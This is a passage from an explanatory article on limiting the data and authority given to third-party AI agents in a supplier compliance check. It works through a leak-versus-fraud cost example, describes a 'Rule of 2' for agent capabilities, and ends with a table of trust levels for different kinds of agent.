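Every restriction so far assumes that the manufacturer knows what the compliance firm needs, but the manufacturer hired the firm because it lacks that knowledge. For instance, a supplier with a harmless name might hold its account at a sanctioned bank. If the manufacturer removed all bank details, it would hide the fact an expert would have noticed.

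*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, notes that an agent can avoid all leaks by returning nothing, so any measure of leakage has to take usefulness into account. Missing information can also make a deal fail. In the negotiations between agents in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), safeguards blocked 13 attempted trades: eight when the agents had the least information, five when they had coarse information, and none when they had full information. The numbers are small, but the trend is what one would expect.

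This is a strong objection to sending only three fields, but it doesn't justify sending whole records. The manufacturer can send the name of each supplier's bank without the account number. It can also ask the firm in advance which fields its agent uses and why, and have a person judge the answer once instead of having a model judge it in every job.

A client should compare sending whole records with the best limited option. Suppose whole records would let the firm prevent €30,000 of fraud a year, and a leak would cost €400,000. Sending them would seem worthwhile if the yearly chance of a leak was below 7.5%. But if bank names and account codes would already prevent €25,000 of that fraud, and leaking them would do little harm, the account numbers add only €5,000. Sending the account numbers too would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a leak was below 1.25%, and the manufacturer cannot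 know that it is.

### What to entrust to whom

Before deciding what the other side gets, the manufacturer should check what its own agent can do. AEPD recommends, as a minimum, a "Rule of 2", under which an agent may combine at most two of three things: reading uncontrolled input, reaching sensitive data, and acting without supervision. The purchasing agent reads a stranger's messages and can reach the supplier database, so a person should approve what it changes or sends, unless filters like those of Abdelnabi and colleagues bring the messages or the data under control.

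The limits in the table are judgements for a job like the supplier check, and a client whose secrets would do more harm if leaked should set stricter ones. The last row separates an agent that the client found on its own from one whose operator has signed a contract.

| Who gets the work | Data it may reasonably receive | Authority it may reasonably receive | What would justify more |
|---|---|---|---|
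| **Tool in a sandbox on the client's computer** | Everything the job needs, including bank details, if the tool has no way to send data out | Reading the records; changes only through calls that a person or a fixed rule approves | A review of each new version; for internet access, a review of what the tool sends and to whom |
| **Remote tool** | The fields in a narrow schema, with no free text | Answering single calls; no access to the client's other systems | A contract with the operator; an audit; proof of which code is running |
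| **Attested agent** | Sensitive fields that the attested program can't send out | A short-lived permission for one task | Attested subcontractors; servers that the firm's own staff can't open; a repeated audit |
| **Opaque agent under contract** | Names, countries and registration numbers; codes in place of account numbers | Reading a few fields for a limited time; no changes and no payments | An approved list of subcontractors; audits; insurance; evidence that a particular field improves the result |
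| **Opaque agent from an open catalogue** | Only what the client could bear to see published | None | A verified legal identity and a contract, followed by small jobs with known answers |
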